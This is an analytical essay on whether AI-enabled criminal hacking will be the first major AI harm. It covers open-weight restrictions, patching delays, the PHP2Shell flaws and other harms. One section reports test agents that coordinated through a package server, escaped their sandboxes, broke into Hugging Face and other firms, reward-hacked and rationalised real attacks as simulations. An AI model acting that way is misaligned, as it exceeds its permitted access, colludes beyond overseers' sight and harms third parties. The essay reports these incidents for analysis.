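Gates also endorses proposals for AI rules from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*). Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models that compete with free ones, so they would gain commercially from a limit on open release. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the limit is a good idea, though it may still be justified.

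### The dispute over restricting open models

Defenders and researchers have good reasons to want access to model weights. AISI points out that an organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sharing data, adapt it, and count on it staying available and unchanged. Some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights. A hospital investigating a break-in might reasonably refuse to upload patient records to an outside service. Filters are another obstacle, since one that can't distinguish attackers from defenders will block both. Gates himself complained that Anthropic's filters were too strict.

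His platforms would keep the customisation but lose most of the privacy. Weaker models would remain available, which partly solves this because many defensive jobs don't need a frontier model. Developers can also give trusted defenders special access. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside the launch. That work shows how useful such a model is for defence, but it didn't require Z.ai to publish any weights. Special access works less well for small organisations, because firms with no security staff are the least likely to be approved by a developer.

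Opinion among supporters of open models may be shifting. Nathan Lambert, who writes about them regularly, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) at the end of October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". Lambert thought the disclosures had probably brought more people and money into fixing software, and warned against treating cryptocurrency thefts as proof of a new kind of harm, since that industry has always had them.

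A harder objection for Gates is that Congress can't control what a company in Beijing publishes, so a purely American rule would mostly restrict American developers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and by Raschka's figures the best American one trails them by about three months. If a law had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on December 1, criminals could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better and had been available for almost a month.

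It would still have some effect. Congress could regulate American companies that host Chinese models, which would be useful because the largest models need so much memory to run, though a gang could rent servers elsewhere. Gates also wants an agreement with China on cyber and biological risks, with progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. Moonshot's cuts and Z.ai's initial limits on access suggest that Chinese developers see some of the same dangers. But voluntary restraint can end within weeks. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and by mid-October Epoch AI was counting it among open-weight models.

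Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In June, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that progress in open models had made restricting Mythos pointless. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In the newsletter's interpretation, the agencies had concluded that it was no longer possible to keep these abilities from malicious people.

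This is right about the abilities that people can already download. No law passed in 2027 will take Kimi K3.1 Pro away from anyone. But Astra can do things that no open model could do in December 2026, and a restriction could still delay the spread of those abilities. How much a delay is worth depends on what defenders do with the time. The irreversibility of release is also the best argument for testing models beforehand, because a developer that finds a problem a week after publishing the weights can do nothing about it.

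Finally, some people think no new rules are needed because product liability and the companies' own interests will keep AI safe. Klein put this argument to Gates, describing it as the governing view in Washington and attributing it to Trump, his adviser David Sacks and, to a degree, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Gates reacted with disbelief. He called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" and said that drugs, aircraft and cars all face safety rules as well as lawsuits.

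Self-interest has already led to some restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and Moonshot weakened its model, though no law required either. But Moonshot gave up little, since the model it released still came within a point of Opus 5.5 at coding. There is no reason to expect the same restraint from a company that would lose customers by it.

Liability works especially poorly against extortion. A hospital that sued a model's developer would have to find out which model the gang had used, which investigators often can't do. It would also have to prove that the gang would have failed without the model, and persuade a court to hold the developer liable for someone else's crime. If the developer was in China, the hospital would have to collect any damages there. A company that expects almost none of these suits to succeed has little reason to let them influence what it publishes.

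## Whether defenders can keep up

Gates's forecast would be wrong if the same models help defenders fix flaws as fast as they help criminals find them. For both sides, finding a flaw now takes less time than the work that follows.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability usually begins as a programmer's mistake, and years can pass before anyone notices it. A well-meaning person who finds it reports it privately to the software's maintainers. They have to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Once they publish the fix, everyone who runs the software has to install it. Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the mistake.

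AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others. GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, but people still have to check vulnerability reports. For PHP, the programming language behind most websites, a small group of volunteers and contractors reads every report and tries to reproduce it (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, before the emergency described below, the group published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

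Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the best-known figures on time to exploit, based on flaws that attackers have used. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 32 days in 2021–2022 and five days in 2023, too early for AI to explain much of the drop.

Verizon's 2024 breach study found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be under attack. About 8% were still open after a year. The 2025 edition found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it examined in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network during the year, in a median of 32 days. All of these figures predate Mythos Preview.

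A simple model shows which of the two intervals matters more. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the fix every *h* days, and a working exploit appears *T* days after the fix. The average system is then open to a working exploit for

exposure = (*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*T*/*h*) days

| Time to exploit (*T*) | Time to fix half the systems (*h*) | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 55 days | 53 days |
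| 5 days | 55 days | 75 days |
| 0 days | 55 days | 79 days |
| 0 days | 28 days | 40 days |

Attackers have already gained most of what they can get from speed. If AI cuts their delay from five days to nothing, average exposure rises by only about four days. If defenders install fixes twice as fast, exposure falls by half, even against attackers who have an exploit on the first day. (Attackers who strike before a fix exists add to the exposure day for day.)

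The model underestimates delays at the slowest organisations, though. It predicts that 1% of systems would still be open after a year, but Verizon found about 8%.

### Thousands of flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it kept Mythos Preview from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, let a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations use it to search for flaws in important software. On May 22, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

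The open-source part of Project Glasswing shows where the backlog formed. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026) summarises the results of scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the numbers of vulnerabilities disclosed and fixed.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged | 23,019 |
| Outside security firms checked | 1,752 |
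| The firms confirmed as real | About 1,590 |
| Maintainers received | 1,596 |
| Maintainers fixed | 97 |

Maintainers had fixed only 6% of the flaws reported to them. That is less bad than it sounds, because the programme was about two months old and many of the reports must have been recent. People who find flaws usually give maintainers 90 days before disclosing them publicly. Tracking each flaw for the same length of time after it was reported would give a fairer measure.

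The earlier stages are more worrying. Maintainers had received reports of about as many flaws as the outside firms had confirmed, which suggests that human checking limited how quickly flaws were reported. More than 21,000 flagged flaws had still not been checked. If nine in ten of those were real, as in the checked sample, that left about 19,000 that a criminal with a similar model might find first.

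A well-staffed organisation can go much faster. Mozilla, which pays engineers to work on Firefox, fixed 271 of the flaws in a single version of the browser. Most copies update themselves, so users had to do almost nothing. A volunteer who maintains a small library has neither paid engineers nor automatic updates.

In an August 27 open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, AI developers and security companies argued that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They expected attacks to become far more widespread within months, but said AI also offered a "defenders' window" for repairing weaknesses that had built up over years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) counted more than 100 signatory companies besides the four it named, and TechInformed later counted more than 150 organisations, including major banks.

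The signatories wanted a globally coordinated response and wider access for defenders to AI models with strong cyber skills. They also asked governments to pay for some of the defence, as Gates does. Many of them sell the models and security products that such money would buy. But they would also have had reason to play down the danger from their own technology. The Glasswing figures support their main point that finding flaws is no longer enough.

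### The PHP emergency

Eight weeks after the letter, PHP's maintainers had to take two dangerous flaws through all these steps. Nearly 70% of identifiable websites use the language, according to The Straits Times' *What is PHP and why did it take government websites offline?* (2026). On October 21 the maintainers released fixes for the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which had been in the software for more than a decade. Under the right conditions, either could let a stranger run commands on a server without a password. In both, PHP failed to clean up its memory properly when a request went wrong.

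According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing a problem from an outside audit in 2024 saw the first signs of one of the flaws that news reports credited AI with finding. Nobody could find a way to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation called "a structural failure".

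On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif sent in a working attack. Calif was auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day. The Foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority.

In this case, AI seems to have contributed most by showing that a known weakness was dangerous. That fits the controlled tests, where the newest models had improved most clearly at building exploits. It also shows how defenders can benefit from having an exploit themselves. After two years of vague worry without a fix, a demonstration led to one in 71 days. Access to a strong model wasn't enough, since the Foundation had helped scan PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year and does not credit that scan with revealing the danger.

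Getting the fix onto servers was a separate job. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who works on AI security for the Foundation, explains that PHP's maintainers publish only source code. Other groups turn it into the packages that people install, and each of them had to include the fix, so the team secretly shared the fix with them before the release. The team also worked with companies that filter traffic to websites, such as Cloudflare, so they could block attacks on sites that hadn't installed the fix.

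The PHP flaws stayed secret almost until the fixes were released. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, points out that the attackers must have stolen the details or found the flaw themselves. On October 20 the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. The software supplier Chainguard then published repaired versions more than six hours early, so attackers could compare them with the old code while most users had no fix. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug affecting 70% of the world's websites* therefore overstated the defenders' success when it reported that researchers had identified the weakness "before hackers could exploit it".

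The governments of the Netherlands, France, Denmark and Finland took websites offline, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026). The EU's computer emergency team had warned that some sites should stay down until their operators had installed the fix. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had worked.

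Mass attempts began soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), but almost none worked. The security company GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers that record attacks, lists 209,276 attempts by October 28 in *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). Two succeeded, both that morning and from the same internet address. Sanabria, a security analyst who had seen no evidence of a real breach, wrote at about that time that the publicly available exploits didn't seem to work.

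The time to exploit in this case was minus four days if measured to the first known attempt, and almost seven days if measured to the first success GreyNoise recorded. Both figures could be accurate if a skilled group had the details early and everyone else needed a week. A dataset that mixes attempts with successes could therefore make attackers look faster or slower than they are.

Whittaker credits the coordinated release with preventing a wave of hacked websites, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. The luck matters more for the future, because a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra might have built a reliable exploit within hours of seeing the fix, and criminals may be able to download a comparable model by early 2027.

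The repairs continued after October. Another flaw became public two days after the first fixes, with a fix due about four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Dusch considered it minor, and users could protect themselves by changing one setting. On November 19 the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

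Some systems may never get a fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions receive no official fix. The Foundation helped others prepare unofficial ones, but someone has to know about them and install them. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment. These devices are fairly safe if strangers can't reach them over the internet, but owners of old routers are unlikely to have checked whether theirs are exposed.

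### When the repair causes the outage

Operators took the government websites offline in October as a precaution. A rushed repair can also take a system down by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, with no attacker involved.

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Officials and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, although so many failures in one week looked suspicious. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage.

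The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), described an indirect link between AI and outages. Organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and rushed patches can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence said this caused the NSA's outage. That was one outage out of five, so the week's outages are weak evidence that AI is making computer systems less reliable in general.

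The episode still complicates Gates's forecast. An outage caused by patching doesn't support his warning about criminals with unprotected models, but people who lose a service rarely care whether a criminal or a bad update caused it, and news outlets would probably call a failure at an airline or a bank a "cyber event" in either case.

The advice to patch faster is also hard to follow. A hospital that tests each fix for two weeks is less likely to crash its own systems, but the faster attackers build exploits, the more that delay adds to the risk of a break-in.

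### Who gains, and how soon

Optimists about defence point out that a software maker can search a new version of its code for flaws before release, while criminals can only start afterwards. One fix can then protect every copy of the program. Small firms also benefit if a large company runs their systems. For example, a bakery whose website is hosted by a big company may have been safe from PHP2Shell before the bakery's owner had heard of it.

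For this to work, makers must remove serious flaws faster than they add new ones and faster than better models uncover old ones. The evidence so far is mixed. Months after Mozilla fixed those 271 flaws, Mythos 5.2 still found about twice as much in Firefox as the model before it. PHP's maintainers had to fix seven more critical flaws within a month of their emergency. Makers may be working through a large but finite number of old mistakes, or every new model may find more that earlier models missed.

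If criminals can download an open-weight model four to seven months after defenders get a similar one, defenders have roughly that long to find, fix and patch the flaws it can reveal. PHP's maintainers took 71 days to produce a fix after they saw the attack. If organisations then took another 55 days to install half of the fixes, as in Verizon's data, the total would be 126 days, or just over four months. So even if defenders found the flaw on the first day, only about half of the systems would be safe by the time the first criminals had the model.

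Pessimists worry about repair, because a model that finds flaws in a system doesn't help its owner much if nobody can fix them. A hospital may run a scanner on old software that only the scanner's maker can change. A water utility may have no spare system to use while it installs a fix. A small manufacturer may depend on a program whose developer went out of business.

Extortionists also choose their victims, so the average level of security is a poor predictor of the number of attacks. If AI helps 95% of firms patch within a day, a gang with a cheap scanning tool can still look for the other 5%, much as the attacker in Amazon's firewall case gave up on well-defended networks and moved on. The gang would run short of victims only if those firms were too few, too poor or too well backed up to be worth extorting.

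Patching also doesn't stop attackers who trick people into letting them in. Malicious email and phishing started about half of the ransomware attacks in Sophos's survey, and the Binance thieves got in with a fake job interview. Defenders can use AI to filter messages and spot intruders, but software makers can't release one fix that stops employees everywhere from being fooled.

The optimists are probably right about browsers, cloud services and other software with paid maintainers and automatic updates. But for the year that Gates's forecast covers, the pessimists have the better case, because hospitals and utilities take many years to replace equipment, while open-weight models catch up with frontier models in months.

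Better data could change that judgement. The most useful would be patching times by size and type of organisation, with the slowest tenth shown separately. Censys tracks PHP patching by country, network and version, but an internet scan often can't show whether a server belongs to a hospital or an individual. If the share of hospital systems still unpatched after 90 days fell sharply through 2027, the pessimists would lose their best argument.

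Software makers could also scan the same program with each new model, on the same budget, and publish the number of serious old flaws it finds. A falling count would mean that the supply of old flaws is running out. Investigators could report how many break-ins used a flaw that already had a fix, and how old the fix was. Sophos found a decline in exploited flaws, which supports the optimists, but much of that decline probably came before the newest models.

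None of this would show whether AI tools caused an improvement. That would require comparing similar organisations with and without the tools. Insurers could try, because they know both their customers' defences and their claims, but careful firms are more likely to adopt new tools, which would skew the comparison. Anthropic, which has already expanded Glasswing in stages, could avoid this problem if more hospitals apply for the next stage than it can accept. It could choose among them at random, then compare the number of break-ins at accepted and rejected hospitals a year later.

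## Whether cybercrime comes before other AI harms

Even if defenders fall behind in 2027, criminal hacking can't be the first major harm from AI if another harm has already met the same standard. According to GeekWire, Gates's August essay also covers several other candidates: lost jobs, fraud and deepfakes, engineered disease, machines that governments allow to kill, and changes to childhood.

The standard requires $100 million in losses, ten deaths, or a day without an essential service for 100,000 people, and it counts only damage due to AI. Most of the other harms aren't single attacks, so this comparison adds up the damage from each kind of harm within twelve months.

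### Fraud, chatbots and jobs

Fraud is the strongest candidate for the first major harm. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. That theft alone was too small to meet the standard. But the FBI's report for 2025, its first to count AI-related complaints separately, lists more than 22,000, with losses of about $890 million. If AI caused even an eighth of those losses, fraud has met the standard.

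Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the $890 million figure could be too high or too low. The AI tools scammers use are often small, specialised programs for copying a voice or a face, so fraud may be the first major harm from AI but not the first from frontier AI.

The standard also misses some serious harms that nobody can sensibly measure in dollars or days of lost service. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Users had been asking it to undress real people in photographs.

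Chatbots may already have caused major harm to their users in 2025. Lawsuits and news reports have linked chatbots to at least ten deaths that year, most of them suicides. With so many people using chatbots, it is hard to tell whether they caused these deaths. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the world's average suicide rate, roughly nine per 100,000, about 70,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. The conversations themselves are better evidence, and according to the lawsuits, some show a chatbot encouraging someone in danger.

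Job losses could easily pass the test of size. If each lost job costs a worker $50,000 in wages over a year, 2,000 lost jobs add up to $100 million. According to Forrest and Caravello's *Bill Gates on the "Turbulent AI Era"*, Gates thinks entry-level and mid-level workers are most at risk, including those in sales, customer support and software.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Both studies predate the models of 2026. Lost wages also overstate the loss to society, because the employer keeps the money that the worker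 loses.

### State attacks and biological weapons

Government hackers could do more damage than a criminal gang. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the United States blamed on Russian military intelligence, caused about $10 billion in damage without modern AI. The best-known report of a state using AI for hacking is still Anthropic's disputed account from November 2025, which describes spying but no damage on this scale.

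State attacks also overlap with crime. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and the FBI blamed the same North Korean group for the thefts from Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026. If a ranking separates state attacks from crime, the largest theft of 2026 has to be counted twice or assigned arbitrarily to one category.

There is no publicly known case of a biological attack that AI made possible. Earlier attempts show how much the physical work matters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 is not known to have harmed anyone.

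AI may help less with that physical work than with planning. In early 2026 the research organisation Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on several individual tasks, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't rule out a larger effect today.

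Safeguards against such help are imperfect. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that two Claude models had knowingly given small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts in Anthropic's tests. Even so, extortion requires only a computer and a victim, so there is good reason to expect it before a biological attack.

### Models that broke out of their tests

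Gates said the "big impact" of AI getting out of control was years away. Three months earlier, AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company without being told to.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet connection, but it could fetch software packages from an internal server. As is common in such tests, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products.

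OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May. On May 12, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the package server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and began using the server as a message board. Within two weeks, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw some of the messages and internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call responders advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day agents were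 communicating again, this time through folder names.

Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Many of its agents had impossible or nearly impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The agents looked for answers online and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. On July 10 one agent found 14 users' login credentials already exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Between July 11 and July 13 agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copy four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines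 in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, a day after an alarm that agents were attacking its own network. By then the agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents gained nothing from this. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some kept searching for a proper solution because they had read that the public version of ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version didn't check this. This is an extreme case of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during the model's training, where it had sometimes earned rewards.

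Some agents read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical, and left without taking part. Another agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after a second agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's account includes many embarrassing details, which makes it more credible. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13, so their work can't show why staff failed to act on the warnings in May and June.

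#### Anthropic and Meta

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular left them connected. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

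- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the setting was a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
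- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic found encouraging, but it acknowledged that three uncontrolled cases couldn't establish a pattern. The first search had also missed some records. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

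Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. In its September assessment, it gave the models' reasoning a larger role. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic named two faults, recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Opus 4.7 had enough evidence to stop, so the open connection can't fully explain what happened.

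In another case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On August 5, Meta confirmed a similar incident, in which its Muse Spark model exploited a flaw in another company's systems during a test. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the other company's internal systems. Less than four weeks before confirming the incident, Meta (2026) had rated the same model's loss-of-control capabilities as "moderate or lower".

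Two days before Gates's October interview, Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had sent them a made-up tip about an unsolved murder in July. The model was interacting with randomly chosen websites as part of a test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

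None of these incidents is known to have caused major harm. The companies reported no deaths, no prolonged outage of an essential service and nothing close to $100 million in damage. But the Hugging Face attack meets the causation test more clearly than any criminal case so far, because the agents chose the target and carried out the attack themselves.

### Between misuse and loss of control

The attack on Hugging Face involved two of the things Gates warned about, a very capable model and missing safeguards, but no bad people. The lack of malice made little difference to the staff trying to contain the attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement before knowing the source, and its chief executive later said there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

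A single crime could also involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a gang tells an agent to extort one manufacturer, and the agent publishes a malicious package to get in, as Mythos 5 did. The package might then disable a hospital that the gang never targeted. The gang would have misused the agent without choosing or controlling the worst of the damage.

The incidents support Gates's warning about criminals in one respect, because the OpenAI agents attacked a working company whose staff could detect them, whereas AISI's cyber ranges have had few or no defences. But the agents had far more computing power than most gangs could afford, and OpenAI found that they used the message board more when they had more room to reason. This advantage over gangs may not last, because capable open-weight models are already cheap to run.

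OpenAI expects criminals to copy the method, and in its technical report it calls attacks by groups of agents a "credible near-term threat". It estimated afterwards that the instructions and software around its products could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer, but a gang running its own model would not have to use those safeguards.

The incidents fit Gates's timetable less well. The large impact he mentioned may well be years away, but agents have already carried out a sophisticated attack on their own. No documented criminal case shows agents doing as much with so little direction.

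Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work after the incidents. Pausing was expensive, so the companies evidently thought the problem already existed.

### What experts expect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on each risk but does not rank the risks by date. It treats criminal use of AI in hacking and fraud as already happening. It found early warning signs of loss of control but judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for it. The report came out in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and the summer's incidents, so that judgement is out of date.

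In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI would almost certainly make hacking more effective over the following two years, but that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026. The forecast was about deliberate attackers, so it wasn't strictly wrong, but the Centre appears to have underestimated how soon AI would be able to carry out such attacks.

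In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey of global risks, about 1,300 experts and leaders ranked "cyber insecurity" sixth over the next two years and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th. Over ten years, the AI category rose to fifth. This broadly matches Gates's order, but many of the respondents specialise in neither subject, and cyber insecurity includes attacks that don't use AI.

Specialists in more extreme risks are more worried about those risks. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute found that a model had apparently already done so.

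The director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also gave most weight to biological misuse in an October 2026 speech on AI. MI5 has secret intelligence that outside researchers don't, so its judgement may be better informed, but they can't check it. The service concentrates on terrorism and hostile states, so it would naturally give more attention to a biological attack than to ordinary extortion.

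The starkest warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. The Hugging Face agents support this argument, since they broke into a company partly to satisfy a check that didn't exist. But a takeover would require much more than skill at hacking, and Christiano's timing is a personal judgement. His forecast also doesn't directly contradict Gates, since three years could still count as "years away".

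### Nearness, likelihood and severity

Some of these disagreements arise because people are ranking different things. The table ranks seven harms by nearness, likelihood and severity. Nearness is how soon the first major case came or will probably come. Likelihood is the chance that a case will clearly pass the tests of size and cause by the end of 2030. Severity is how bad the worst plausible outcome would be. The rankings are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

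| Rank | Nearness | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | Job losses | Loss of control |
| 2 | Harm to chatbot users | Fraud | Biological attack |
| 3 | Job losses | **Criminal hacking** | State cyberattacks |
| 4 | **Criminal hacking** | Harm to chatbot users | Job losses |
| 5 | State cyberattacks | State cyberattacks | **Criminal hacking** |
| 6 | Loss of control | Loss of control | Fraud |
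| 7 | Biological attack | Biological attack | Harm to chatbot users |

Job losses rank as the most likely harm because a few thousand would be enough to count. Chatbot harm ranks lower because it is so hard to prove what caused a death. Loss of control would rank much higher in the middle column for anyone who accepts Christiano's estimate.

Criminal hacking doesn't come first in any column. It does better on the question Gates addressed, which harm people would see most dramatically, because fraud and job losses mostly happen out of public view. It also comes first in the nearness column if one counts only sudden, deliberate attacks that use frontier models.

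### Whether the nearest danger crowds out worse ones

A government that prepares mainly for the next year's crime could neglect rarer and much deadlier events. On the biology experts' higher estimate, human-caused epidemics would kill an average of at least 1,500 people a year (1.5% of 100,000), though most years would have no deaths. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Their study covers only one country and one insurance programme, but the gap is still very large.

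Gates says the work on these dangers has to happen at the same time. "We need to work on that," he said of loss of control in the October interview, as quoted by The Express Tribune, and he asked for restrictions against both bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Forrest and Caravello also note that he would support a credible plan to slow AI development worldwide, which would allow more time to address every danger on the list.

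There is some evidence that concern about one AI danger doesn't drive out concern about another. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about AI as a threat to humanity's existence didn't make people less worried about its immediate harms. The question here is the reverse, whether concern about an immediate harm such as cybercrime drives out concern about later ones. The study also measured people's worries rather than government spending.

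Some of the measures Gates wants would help with several dangers at once. Developers can test a model for hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks before release, and a ban on removable safeguards would cover all kinds of misuse. Measures that address only one danger, such as patching hospital computers against extortion or checking synthetic DNA orders to keep someone from making a pathogen, have to compete with each other for money and staff.

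A rule designed around hacking could also miss other dangers. If Congress restricted open-weight models only above a threshold for cyber ability, a developer could keep a model below it by weakening its hacking skills, much as Moonshot tried to do, and still publish a model that gives dangerous help with biology.
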